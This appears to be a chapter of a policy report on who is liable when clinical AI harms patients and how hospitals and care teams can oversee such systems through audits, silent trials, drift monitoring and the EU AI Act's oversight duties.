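Now suppose the program rated the nodule as a probable cancer, but the physician took it for an old scar and overruled the program. The patient suffers the same harm, but she has no claim against the program's maker because the program was right. If the hospital employs the physician, it is still liable for the physician's negligence. The hospital might also be at fault itself if, for example, staff had stopped reading the warnings because so many were false alarms, and it had ignored complaints about them. Otherwise, the patient's whole case depends on showing that the physician was at fault.

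The formal legal test is still what a competent colleague would have done. But this physician had a warning, and there may be proof of it. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some hospitals permanently store the AI's findings with the images. Where they do, the patient's lawyer can show the marked scan in court.

A physician can overrule a warning without being careless. Suppose the program marks nodules as suspicious in 1,000 patients, and 50 of them have cancer. Sending everyone for a biopsy would give 950 people an unnecessary procedure. If the physician dismisses 900 of the warnings and one of those patients has cancer, she was right about the other 899, but any lawsuit would be about the missed cancer.

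### One decision and several defendants

English courts considered liability within clinical teams long before hospitals used machine learning. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*, a premature baby received too much oxygen after a junior doctor misplaced a tube. The baby later went nearly blind. In the Court of Appeal in 1986, the family's lawyers argued for a team standard of care, under which everyone in a specialised unit would have to show the skill that the unit offered. The court rejected this standard because it could make a student nurse negligent for lacking a consultant's skill, and instead judged each person by the post they held. The House of Lords later ordered a new trial on causation because the oxygen was one of several possible causes of the blindness.

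Judging each person by the standard of their post is fair to student nurses, but it works badly for joint decisions. In the case of the tumour board that recommended surgery for a woman with undetected heart failure, a court would assess the surgeon, the oncologist and the nurse separately. It might find that each acted reasonably for someone in their post, given an incomplete record, even though together they gave her poor care. The hospital itself can still be liable, provided she can show what it should have organised differently.

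Software that contributes to a medical decision cannot itself be sued. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* notes that traditional doctrine puts liability on clinicians, which fits poorly with decisions they share with an algorithm, and that opacity makes it harder to establish what caused an error. The patient would have to show what the program contributed and what the physician would have concluded without it. If nobody recorded the physician's opinion before she saw the program's rating, there may be no evidence of what she would have concluded on her own.

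As Cohen points out, the defendants can also blame each other. Their contracts may already have moved liability from one to another. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama wrongful-death case over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities, in which the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. A developer can therefore use Hatherley's premise that a clinician shares in every decision as a defence. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2020) also describes courts as reluctant to hold developers liable.

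That may be changing. Martin Hilbert, who studies algorithms at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that the companies that design, train and deploy AI systems are responsible for what those systems do. The law professor Michelle Mello, who wrote a report on medical AI with Cohen, thinks courts are well equipped to resolve the legal issues.

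### Clinicians as liability sinks

In 2024 the intensive care doctor Tom Lawton and colleagues warned that clinicians could become "liability sinks" for AI. A hospital expects its physicians to use a program they cannot change, and they cannot see how it reaches its recommendations, but they are legally responsible for the decision. When the program is wrong, the claim goes to the physician or her insurer. This is the legal counterpart of Elish's moral crumple zone, but it concerns who pays.

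Physicians seem to accept that liability falls on them. The title of *It's still 100% on me* (2026) quotes an interviewed physician, who explained that they were the one prescribing. The participants wanted AI tools to put them in touch with other physicians, partly as protection against errors and lawsuits. Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, says in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) that health care providers are the liable party in most US states, whether or not they used AI.

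Who is liable also matters for safety, because whoever pays for an error has a reason to prevent it. Suppose a flaw in a program causes one missed cancer in each of fifty hospitals, each claim costs $1 million, and the developer could have fixed the flaw for $5 million. If the developer had to pay the $50 million in claims, fixing the flaw would save it $45 million. If the hospitals pay, each sees a single claim that looks like one physician's mistake, and none of them can change the program.

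There are good objections to this argument. Most physicians have insurance or an employer that pays, so "sink" exaggerates what they lose personally, though being sued is miserable even for a doctor who pays nothing. In a survey of breast imaging specialists described in *Radiologist burnout*, over 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. A large hospital can also bargain with the developer before it buys, though a small clinic probably can't. Physicians are also sometimes the only people who could have caught the error. If the physician knew that the woman had smoked for forty years but the program did not have that information, relieving the physician of liability would remove a reason to use it. As with moral blame, the argument is strongest for faults that only the developer could find.

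### What mock jurors decide

Lawyers used to expect the law to discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice. In a 2019 article discussed in Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, Nicholson Price and colleagues reasoned that courts judge doctors by the standard of care, which is roughly what competent doctors normally do. The safest course was therefore to use AI only to confirm a decision already made. That would waste much of its value, since software can improve a diagnosis only when its answer differs from the doctor's.

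Experiments with mock jurors, volunteers who read about a case and judge it, suggest that following AI advice can reduce a physician's risk of liability. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four stories in which an AI system recommended standard or nonstandard treatment, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the AI had recommended standard treatment, participants judged physicians who accepted the advice less harshly than those who rejected it. When it had recommended nonstandard treatment, physicians who rejected the advice and gave standard treatment got no similar protection. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, likewise conclude from the American evidence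 that jurors are more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting AI advice.

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports mock trials by the psychologist Michael Bernstein and colleagues that closely resemble the case where a physician overrules a correct warning. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. When the AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient. In another, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. When the AI had flagged the cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient. Both figures were higher than when the AI had also missed the abnormality. The figures alone don't measure the AI's effect, because many participants would have found against the radiologist anyway.

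Fewer participants found against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate, reasonably, since a warning from a program that is usually wrong is weak evidence that the radiologist was careless. A radiologist's lawyer should therefore present that figure to the jury, and a hospital should know it before any trial. Bernstein's team also found that double-checking the AI's results could improve jurors' view of the radiologist, though radiologists may not have time to do it.

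Bernstein worries about defensive medicine, in which doctors order scans and tests mainly to protect themselves. The verdicts also support Grote and Berens's fear that doctors will defer to software for the same reason. Hatherley expects the threat of a lawsuit to keep developers careful, but it could also make clinicians worse at checking the developers' products.

Jurors also have to decide how to treat the software when they assign fault. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 US participants divided the fault for harm involving generative AI among the victim, the organisation that deployed the system, its user and the system itself. A third gave the system some of the fault. The researchers then told participants that the system was not a legal person and could not bear any. When participants divided the fault again, they often moved the system's share to the user and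 the victim.

This can cost a victim a lot of money. Many American states reduce her compensation by her share of the fault, and some deny it entirely once that share passes a threshold, so going from 50% to 51% can eliminate the award. Explaining such a rule to the participants seldom changed how they divided the fault. The experiment was not specifically about hospitals, but it gives a patient's lawyer a reason to avoid calling the software an agent, since jurors who blame the machine may end up reducing the patient's compensation.

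All these people read short summaries on their own. Real jurors hear from experts on both sides and have to agree with each other. In many European countries, there is no jury, and a court-appointed expert assesses the doctor's care.

### The American Medical Association's framework

On 29 October 2026 the American Medical Association published a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and the health organisations that deploy AI (Muoio, 2026, *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). Its central rule is that accountability should fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent or limit the harm. The association argues that physicians should not have to act as the safeguard against AI harming patients when so much of the technology is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for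 clinical AI*).

Policy that the association adopted in November adds some detail:

| Party | What the association wants |
|---|---|
| Physicians | Legal protection if they used the product as intended and it still injured a patient |
| Developers and vendors | Adequate liability insurance, and disclosure of a product's limitations and performance data |
| Hospitals, health systems, insurers and vendors | Responsibility for harmful errors when they require physicians to use a particular product |

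*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also opposes vendors' indemnification clauses, in which a customer promises to cover the vendor's losses if somebody sues. A hospital that signed one could prove that the program was defective and still have to pay. The clause would then defeat the central rule, because the party paying would be unable to repair the program.

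The rule gives sensible answers in the case of the missed tumour. If the program underrates hazy nodules everywhere, its maker would be liable because it was best placed to find out. The hospital would be liable if it used the program on patients for whom NICE had not recommended it, and the physician would be liable if any competent physician would have seen the spiky edges. But the rule offers a physician little protection when she overrules a correct warning, which is where mock jurors are harshest, because she will usually be the party best placed to prevent the harm.

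The framework would reduce what the AMA's members could owe, though that interest does not make its rule wrong. The AMA has pressed for such a reduction for years. An earlier AMA brief on state lobbying treats liability for using AI, and for not using it, as one of three priorities. The AMA has also objected to principles from the Federation of State Medical Boards. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president, told Law360 that those principles would make the physician solely liable, whereas the AMA favours shared liability. Cohen, who does not represent physicians, was also surprised by how much the federation's guidance put on them. He thought hospitals that buy or introduce AI badly should bear some liability, and pointed to developers as well.

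The association asks for protection from liability for everyone who used a product as intended. This goes further than a rule that liability follows the ability to prevent harm, which would sometimes make physicians liable. It would protect the physician in the missed-tumour case, who used the program as intended but might have seen the spiky edges if she had looked.

Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how their systems perform, because flaws in opaque systems are hard to spot. Anderson describes a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and be accountable for them. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI and to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Some companies accept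 a share of the liability, and Anderson sees Doctronic's purchase of malpractice insurance as a possible sign that more will.

To be compensated, an injured patient needs a defendant who can pay and a claim she can prove. Shielding physicians from liability removes the defendant whose conduct is easiest to prove in court and leaves her to sue a company whose product she cannot inspect. If the company is small and uninsured, she could win and collect nothing. The compulsory insurance that the association demands would help with that, but not if she cannot prove the product was defective. Legislators who want to protect physicians should first make it easier to sue developers.

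### Europe makes it easier to sue the maker

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on a hospital's computer or over the internet. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused an injury, but not that anyone was careless.

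Several of its rules deal with the obstacles that Cohen describes. If a patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume a defect if the company refuses. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the patient shows that they are likely. The company can try to rebut the presumption. The company is also liable for defects caused by its own updates, or by its failure to supply an update that the product needed to stay safe.

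The directive also suits joint decisions better than the Alabama case did. A company cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured patient, and it doesn't owe her less because someone else, such as a physician who accepted a bad rating, contributed to the harm. The company may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital afterwards, but the patient doesn't have to wait for them to settle that dispute.

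The woman with the cough could not rely on the new directive, because she lives in England, where the 1987 Act still follows the old one. Products already on the EU market also stay under the old rules, although a product that is modified enough may count as a new product. If the physician overruled a correct warning, the new directive does not help the patient, because the product had no defect.

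A patient also can't rely on a directive against a company until national legislation implements it, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass theirs. Member states sometimes miss such deadlines, and France implemented the 1985 directive ten years late, in 1998. Until a late country legislates, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but that may not allow them to treat software as a product.

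In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law for claims based on fault, the AI liability directive. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume a link between a defendant's fault and the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

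Claims against hospitals and physicians therefore still depend on each country's own rules about fault and proof. In a survey of European radiologists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility when an AI system caused harm, and 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. The new directive brings Europe closer to shared responsibility. But it doesn't help a patient whose hospital gave its radiologist too little time to question a program that wasn't defective. That patient has to prove the hospital's fault under national law.

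## How teams and hospitals can oversee a system in use

Overseeing a system means watching what it does and stepping in when it goes wrong. The overseer needs, at least, information about the patient and the system's weak points, the competence to recognise a bad output, enough time to check, and the authority to overrule the system. A radiologist who has too little time to question a program cannot oversee it, even if that is formally her job. Overseers also need a record of what the system recommended and what people did about it, so that people can learn from mistakes later.

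The physician with 300 prescription renewals had the competence and authority, but not the time. At Duke, no one person met all the requirements for overseeing the sepsis alarm, because the nurse had the information and time, while the physician had the authority to treat.

For *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024) surveyed 19 data scientists and interviewed 61 intensive care clinicians about which tasks to share with AI. They argue that clinicians can be fully accountable for a system only if they can interpret, predict and control it. If they cannot, and the system is less reliable than people, the hospital should stop relying on it or hold someone other than the clinician accountable. If the system is at least as reliable as people, they suggest considering full automation, because clinicians who cannot supervise the system effectively add nothing by overseeing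 it. This position is consistent, but a hospital can apply it only if it knows how reliable the system is when used there.

### One human in the loop, or a team

People usually describe oversight as keeping a "human in the loop", meaning a person who can step in before an automated output does harm. The idea comes from safety-critical machinery, where an operator takes over if the automation fails. *'Team-in-the-loop'* (Morgan, Hashem and colleagues, 2023) objects that hospitals don't work like this, because several professionals usually oversee an important clinical decision, largely by questioning each other.

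Oversight of a system in use can be described with a framework from Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how groups govern what they share. Ostrom called the rules that people actually follow "rules in use". Staff learn many of these rules on the job, and they may never have been written down. The framework sorts them into seven kinds, and three questions matter most for overseeing software.

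The first question is who may decide. Position rules define the posts in a team, and choice rules define what the holder of a post can do in a given situation. In the NHS, a named consultant is responsible for each patient admitted to hospital, and junior doctors' freedom to act depends partly on how far senior colleagues trust them. Software has no post, so a hospital has to decide who can set its output aside. For example, if the program rates the nodule of the woman with the cough as low-risk, the hospital has to decide whether the specialist nurse can insist on a discussion or only mention her doubts to the radiologist.

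Information rules govern who learns what. Senior doctors check juniors' work by asking how they reached a conclusion and how sure they are, although Morgan and colleagues note that harsh questioning can make juniors reluctant to correct their seniors. If a program cannot answer such questions, a person needs to answer them instead. At the lung meeting, the radiologist could be expected to say whether she read the scan before or after seeing the program's rating, and whether the program handles that kind of scan badly. Giving everyone all the technical documentation would be worse, because people overloaded with information miss what matters.

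Aggregation rules determine how separate contributions become one decision. Clinical teams usually give a consultant's opinion more weight than other members' opinions. Morgan and colleagues worry that software could close off options too early. Software could also lead a team to count the same evidence twice, if a radiologist adopts the program's rating and the team then treats that rating as further support for her opinion. A team could avoid this with a rule that the rating can prompt another look at the scan but never counts as a vote.

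The remaining rules help explain why software may get less supervision than a junior doctor does. Payoff rules set rewards and penalties. A consultant who corrects a trainee gets a better colleague, whereas one who corrects a program may get nothing for the effort. Boundary rules determine who can join the team and with what training. If software takes over the tasks on which trainees learn to judge scans, fewer people will later be competent to oversee it. (Scope rules, the last kind, limit the possible outcomes, as treatment guidelines do.)

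The framework is useful for raising questions that a phrase like "human in the loop" obscures, but Morgan and colleagues collected no new data, and the framework does not show which rules work in a hospital. Spreading oversight across a team also brings back the risk that no one feels responsible, so the hospital must be able to say who meets each of the five requirements.

### The few studies of whole teams

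Nearly all experiments on AI advice test one clinician at a time. Very few researchers have watched several clinicians use a system together, and fewer still have tested whether a team notices when the system is wrong. *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, published in October 2026, calls the science of such teams "in its infancy".

Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI teaming*, put 180 intensive care doctors and nurses from a Swiss teaching hospital into 45 teams of four. Each team treated a simulated patient with a life-threatening condition, such as septic shock. The researchers studied transactive memory, which is team members' knowledge of who knows what, and speaking up, which here means voicing doubts about what a colleague says or does. When transactive memory is good, not everyone has to remember everything, because people know where to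 look.

The AI was a ventilator that automatically adapts a patient's breathing support. Staff got information from it by opening tabs on its screen and looking for patterns. In one example, a team member disputed a colleague's diagnosis of fluid pressing on the heart, citing the breathing pattern on the ventilator and the sounds from the patient's right lung.

The researchers coded 9,850 events and analysed what immediately followed each kind. In the 22 better-performing teams, members who had just consulted the ventilator were more likely than chance to voice a doubt or suggest a new diagnosis. In the other 23 teams, neither link was clear. After someone asked a colleague for information, doubts and new ideas tended to be less common than expected in both groups.

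Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to contradict a colleague when they can point to a machine's reading. That would be valuable on a ward where nurses hesitate to correct doctors. They also see a risk that people will hide behind the technology and keep their own equally valid doubts to themselves. But the study was observational, and good teams may simply make better use of all their instruments. The comparison with colleagues is also uneven, because a question to a person invites a reply, while someone who looks at a screen has to decide whether to speak next. More importantly for oversight, the study did not test what teams do when the ventilator is wrong, so it does not show whether having the machine helps them challenge the machine itself.

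A study from August 2026 comes closer, because it took place in a working tumour board. Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, gave the records of 17 patients in Mainz, Germany, to two small language models before the meeting. The board discussed each patient as usual, without knowing which cases the models had processed, and saw the models' recommendations only after reaching a decision. An ethics committee had required this order and allowed the board to change its decision only if a model's recommendation revealed something the board had overlooked or misjudged.

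The board changed one of 17 decisions, adding an examination after a model flagged an incidental finding on a CT scan that nobody had followed up. Board members marked the advice as potentially hazardous in 27% of their ratings of one model and 17% of their ratings of the other. The models sometimes confused a biopsy with an operation to remove the tumour, or failed to account for earlier radiotherapy that was recorded in the documents.

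Here, a real team recorded its own judgement before seeing the system's. The board benefited from the forgotten CT finding, and its members could compare the hazardous advice with a plan they had already made. The result is encouraging, but with 17 patients, the true rate of useful changes could be anywhere from almost zero to 29%. No other board saw the advice first, so nobody knows how much the order mattered. The models were small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. A stronger model would probably give dangerous advice less often, but that advice might be harder to recognise.

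*Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies on cancer meetings, covering 23,158 patients. Most compared a system's recommendations with the decisions of a board or ordinary clinicians, and agreement ranged from 23.2% to 99%. Like the oesophageal tool's scores, these figures measure only agreement, so a system that spotted the unexamined CT finding would have scored lower for it.

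One exception is a study that compared decisions at French breast cancer meetings before and after teams began using a program called OncoDoc2. The share of decisions that followed guidelines rose from 79.2% to 93.4%, though other changes over the same period could have contributed. The review by Wu and colleagues may undercount team studies, because its search ended in February 2025 and it left out studies that looked only at how systems influence people's behaviour.

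Researchers know how to design better studies of teams that use AI. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) describes a physical simulation built to estimate how well clinicians spot unsafe recommendations, using eye-tracking and observation of how staff dealt with each other. Yuh and colleagues propose measuring whole-team results first in sepsis teams and cancer meetings, since both already use AI and make decisions at clear points. Such studies should record what people say as well as what they decide. According to the October article on simulation, people working with AI fall back on brief exchanges about the task and leave out the fuller explanations that good teams give each other. If that happens in a cancer meeting, members will have fewer explanations to question.

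### Errors that a team cannot see

Even an excellent team can catch only the errors that show up in the case in front of it.

| Error | Who could notice it | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| The system mistakes a tissue sample for an operation | The surgeon at the meeting | The patient's record |
| The system leaves out heart failure diagnosed elsewhere | Anyone who has examined or talked to the patient | A few minutes and the confidence to speak |
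| The system gets worse after the hospital buys a new scanner | Someone who compares results over time | Results sorted by scanner |
| The system underrates nodules in one ethnic group | The maker, a regulator or several hospitals together | Pooled results sorted by group |

The scanner is an example of drift, a change in how well a system performs after installation. Drift can happen to a locked system because, as *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* explains, the patients, the equipment, the way staff code diagnoses and how common a disease is can all change while the software stays the same.

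*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system can stay accurate overall while getting worse for one hospital, one generation of devices or one group of patients. A hospital that tracks only overall accuracy may miss such a decline. Suppose a program reads 1,000 scans a month and gets 90% right. If its accuracy falls to 70% on the 50 scans that come from a new scanner, it gets 890 right instead of 900. A drop of ten is well within normal monthly variation, so the total would not cause concern. On the new scanner alone, the program gets 35 right instead of 45, which would happen by chance much less than once in a thousand months if its accuracy were still 90%.

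To do this calculation, the hospital has to know which outputs were right. For a nodule, the answer may come from a biopsy next week, from another scan next year or not at all. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of reviews, lists late and missing answers among the unsolved practical problems.

In the meantime, hospitals can track measures that are available sooner, such as how many alerts a system issues and how often clinicians override them. But a fall in overrides, like a high rate of agreement, may mean only that staff have stopped checking the system's output.

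### Silent trials, audits, reports and the off switch

Before clinicians start using a system, the hospital can run a silent trial, as Hatherley recommends, in which nobody acts on the output. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* recommends such trials to find out whether the software works with local equipment, whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy and how it handles unusable scans. A silent trial at the hospital of the woman with the cough might show that the nodule program fails on scans from one of the machines there. It could not show whether radiologists would trust the program too much, because they would never see its output. To find that out, the hospital would also need to compare clinicians' work with and without the program.

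Hospitals can use audits to keep measuring a system's performance once it is in use. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* proposes a committee from several disciplines that approves each use, names someone responsible for it and checks performance by patient group. It also proposes keeping a record of the software version, the relevant input and output, and the clinician's interpretation when the output materially affects care. This record is meant to let hospitals reconstruct a decision without making doctors write defensive notes about everything. The version matters because an auditor who does not know it might average the results of a good release with those of a bad one.

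Incident reports pick up problems that audits were not designed to measure. A nurse who sees the program miss an obvious nodule can report it immediately, whereas the next audit may be months away. But staff report only the errors they notice, so the reports will include few errors from results that looked normal and that nobody checked. As with the triage tool in fifty hospitals, the reports also have to reach someone who can count them together, usually the maker or a regulator.

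The hospital must also be able to turn the system off or go back to an earlier version. It should decide in advance what would make it do either, because after an accident the people who bought the system have reasons to wait for more evidence. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* treats which measurements should trigger action as an open question.

Suppose a hospital has someone independently check 200 of a program's outputs each month. The program normally gets 10% wrong, so the sample should contain about 20 errors. The hospital decides to suspend the program if the check finds more than 30. If the error rate stayed at 10%, this rule would cause a needless suspension about one month in a hundred. If the rate doubled to 20%, the rule would catch it in the first month about 19 times out of 20. If the rate rose only to 13%, the rule would catch it in about one month in six. A lower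 limit would catch small changes sooner but cause more false alarms. The hospital has to choose the limit based on how much an error would harm its patients. For small groups of patients, it may also need results from other hospitals.

Turning off a system is also harder once a hospital depends on it. In the Swedish breast screening trial, mammograms in the software group needed 44% fewer readings by radiologists. A clinic that reduced its staff to match would need almost 80% more readings if it went back to having two radiologists read every mammogram. Without enough radiologists to do them, it would have to keep using a program it no longer trusts or make women wait. A hospital that gives someone the authority to switch off a system therefore also needs a plan for doing the work without it.

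### How much oversight hospitals provide

The available figures suggest that many hospitals do much less than this. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch.

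The title of Yesil's summary goes further than this finding. Researchers often write up a project around the time it goes live, when they have little to report about later oversight, and they may have left out arrangements that a hospital had. The sample is also small. Even if these 12 deployments were typical, as many as a fifth of all deployments could have a formal mechanism without any appearing in the sample. The finding is still worrying, because researchers who describe how they consulted doctors before launch would probably mention a plan to keep doing so.

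A larger American survey was less bleak. According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, 58.1% of a national sample of hospitals monitored AI after installing it in 2024, though most of those did not check continuously for drift. Both findings can be true because a hospital's data team can monitor a model without any clinician taking part. Such a team may find a fall in accuracy but miss the reason for it, such as a new habit on the ward that changed what staff enter in the record.

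In England, *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* (2026) applied a readiness checklist to two NHS deployments after the fact. The hospitals did fairly well on purchasing and data protection, but less well on preparing staff, testing the software locally, and planning how to monitor it and when to stop using it. Staff were also sometimes unsure whom to turn to when a clinician and the AI disagreed. Two deployments are too few to represent the NHS, and nobody tested whether different assessors would score them the same way. The pattern is plausible, though, because a hospital has to deal with purchasing and data protection before it can sign a contract, but it can launch a program without a rule for stopping it.

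Hospitals need strong oversight of their own even when regulators have approved a device. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only three had been tested on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as deaths or readmissions. For almost all cleared devices, a hospital that wants to know whether patients do better has to find out for itself.

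The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) reports in a survey of the American field that clinicians and patients often use AI outside any formal governance. If an oncologist pastes a case into a chatbot on her own phone before a meeting, the hospital has no record of the exchange or the software version, and her colleagues may mistake the chatbot's answer for her own opinion.

### What the rules require, and of whom

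The EU's AI Act divides duties for a high-risk system between the companies that make it and the organisations that use it. Most AI that counts as a medical device is high-risk if an independent body has to assess it before sale.

Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system safely.

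Article 26 requires the hospital to use the system according to the maker's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must monitor the system, and if it has reason to think the system endangers patients, it must suspend use and inform the maker and the authorities. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for a suitable period of at least six months.

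These articles cover four of the five requirements fairly well. Time is the exception, unless "support" includes it, so the physician with 300 renewals could be trained and authorised but still lack the time to read what she signs. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short for cancer care. The woman whose nodule the program rated as low-risk learned that she had cancer 14 months later. By then, a hospital that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted them, unless another law, such as one on medical records, required it to keep them longer.

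None of these duties binds the makers or users of most medical AI yet. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 applies them to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until 2 August 2028 at the latest. (Software that sorts emergency patients by urgency is on a separate list, with an original date of 2 August 2026 and a proposed latest date of 2 December 2027.)

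In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance on how hospitals should govern AI. It advises them to set up a formal governance structure, assess risks and bias, train staff and keep monitoring quality after installation. It also encourages them to report AI-related safety events confidentially to independent organisations, which could reveal problems that many hospitals share. Hospitals can ignore the guidance, and those with the weakest oversight are the most likely to do so.

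The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025) advises individual clinicians on what to do before, during and after using a tool. A doctor can follow such advice immediately, but she cannot detect drift in the tool's performance from her own patients alone or give herself more time.

The European and American rules therefore deal mainly with assigned people and whole organisations, and contain little about teams. Article 14 refers to overseers in the plural, and the Act does not stop a hospital from sharing the work among a team. But it requires two people to confirm a result separately only when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face, and not when a system is used to diagnose cancer. The Act also does not specify who at a meeting should be told that the radiologist saw the rating first, or whether a nurse's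 objection can delay a decision.

Leaving oversight arrangements to hospitals makes sense because a trauma team and a tumour board need different ones, and the few studies of whole teams don't justify imposing one arrangement on everybody. But nobody may make the choice. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the term "accountability vacuum" for cases in which the law exists but nobody has clearly allocated the work of testing, monitoring and correcting a system. It proposes assigning responsibilities for a system's whole life, including investigating incidents and telling patients about them.

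The oversight arrangements for the lung meeting could fit on half a page. The radiologist reads each scan before opening the program's rating and tells the meeting if the rating differs from their own reading. The specialist nurse can send a recommendation back if it rests on a mistake about the patient's life at home. An analyst compares the ratings with biopsy results every month, by scanner and by ethnic group, and sends unexplained differences to the maker. A named manager can suspend the program on any day of the week and has a list of radiologists who will read the scans without it.
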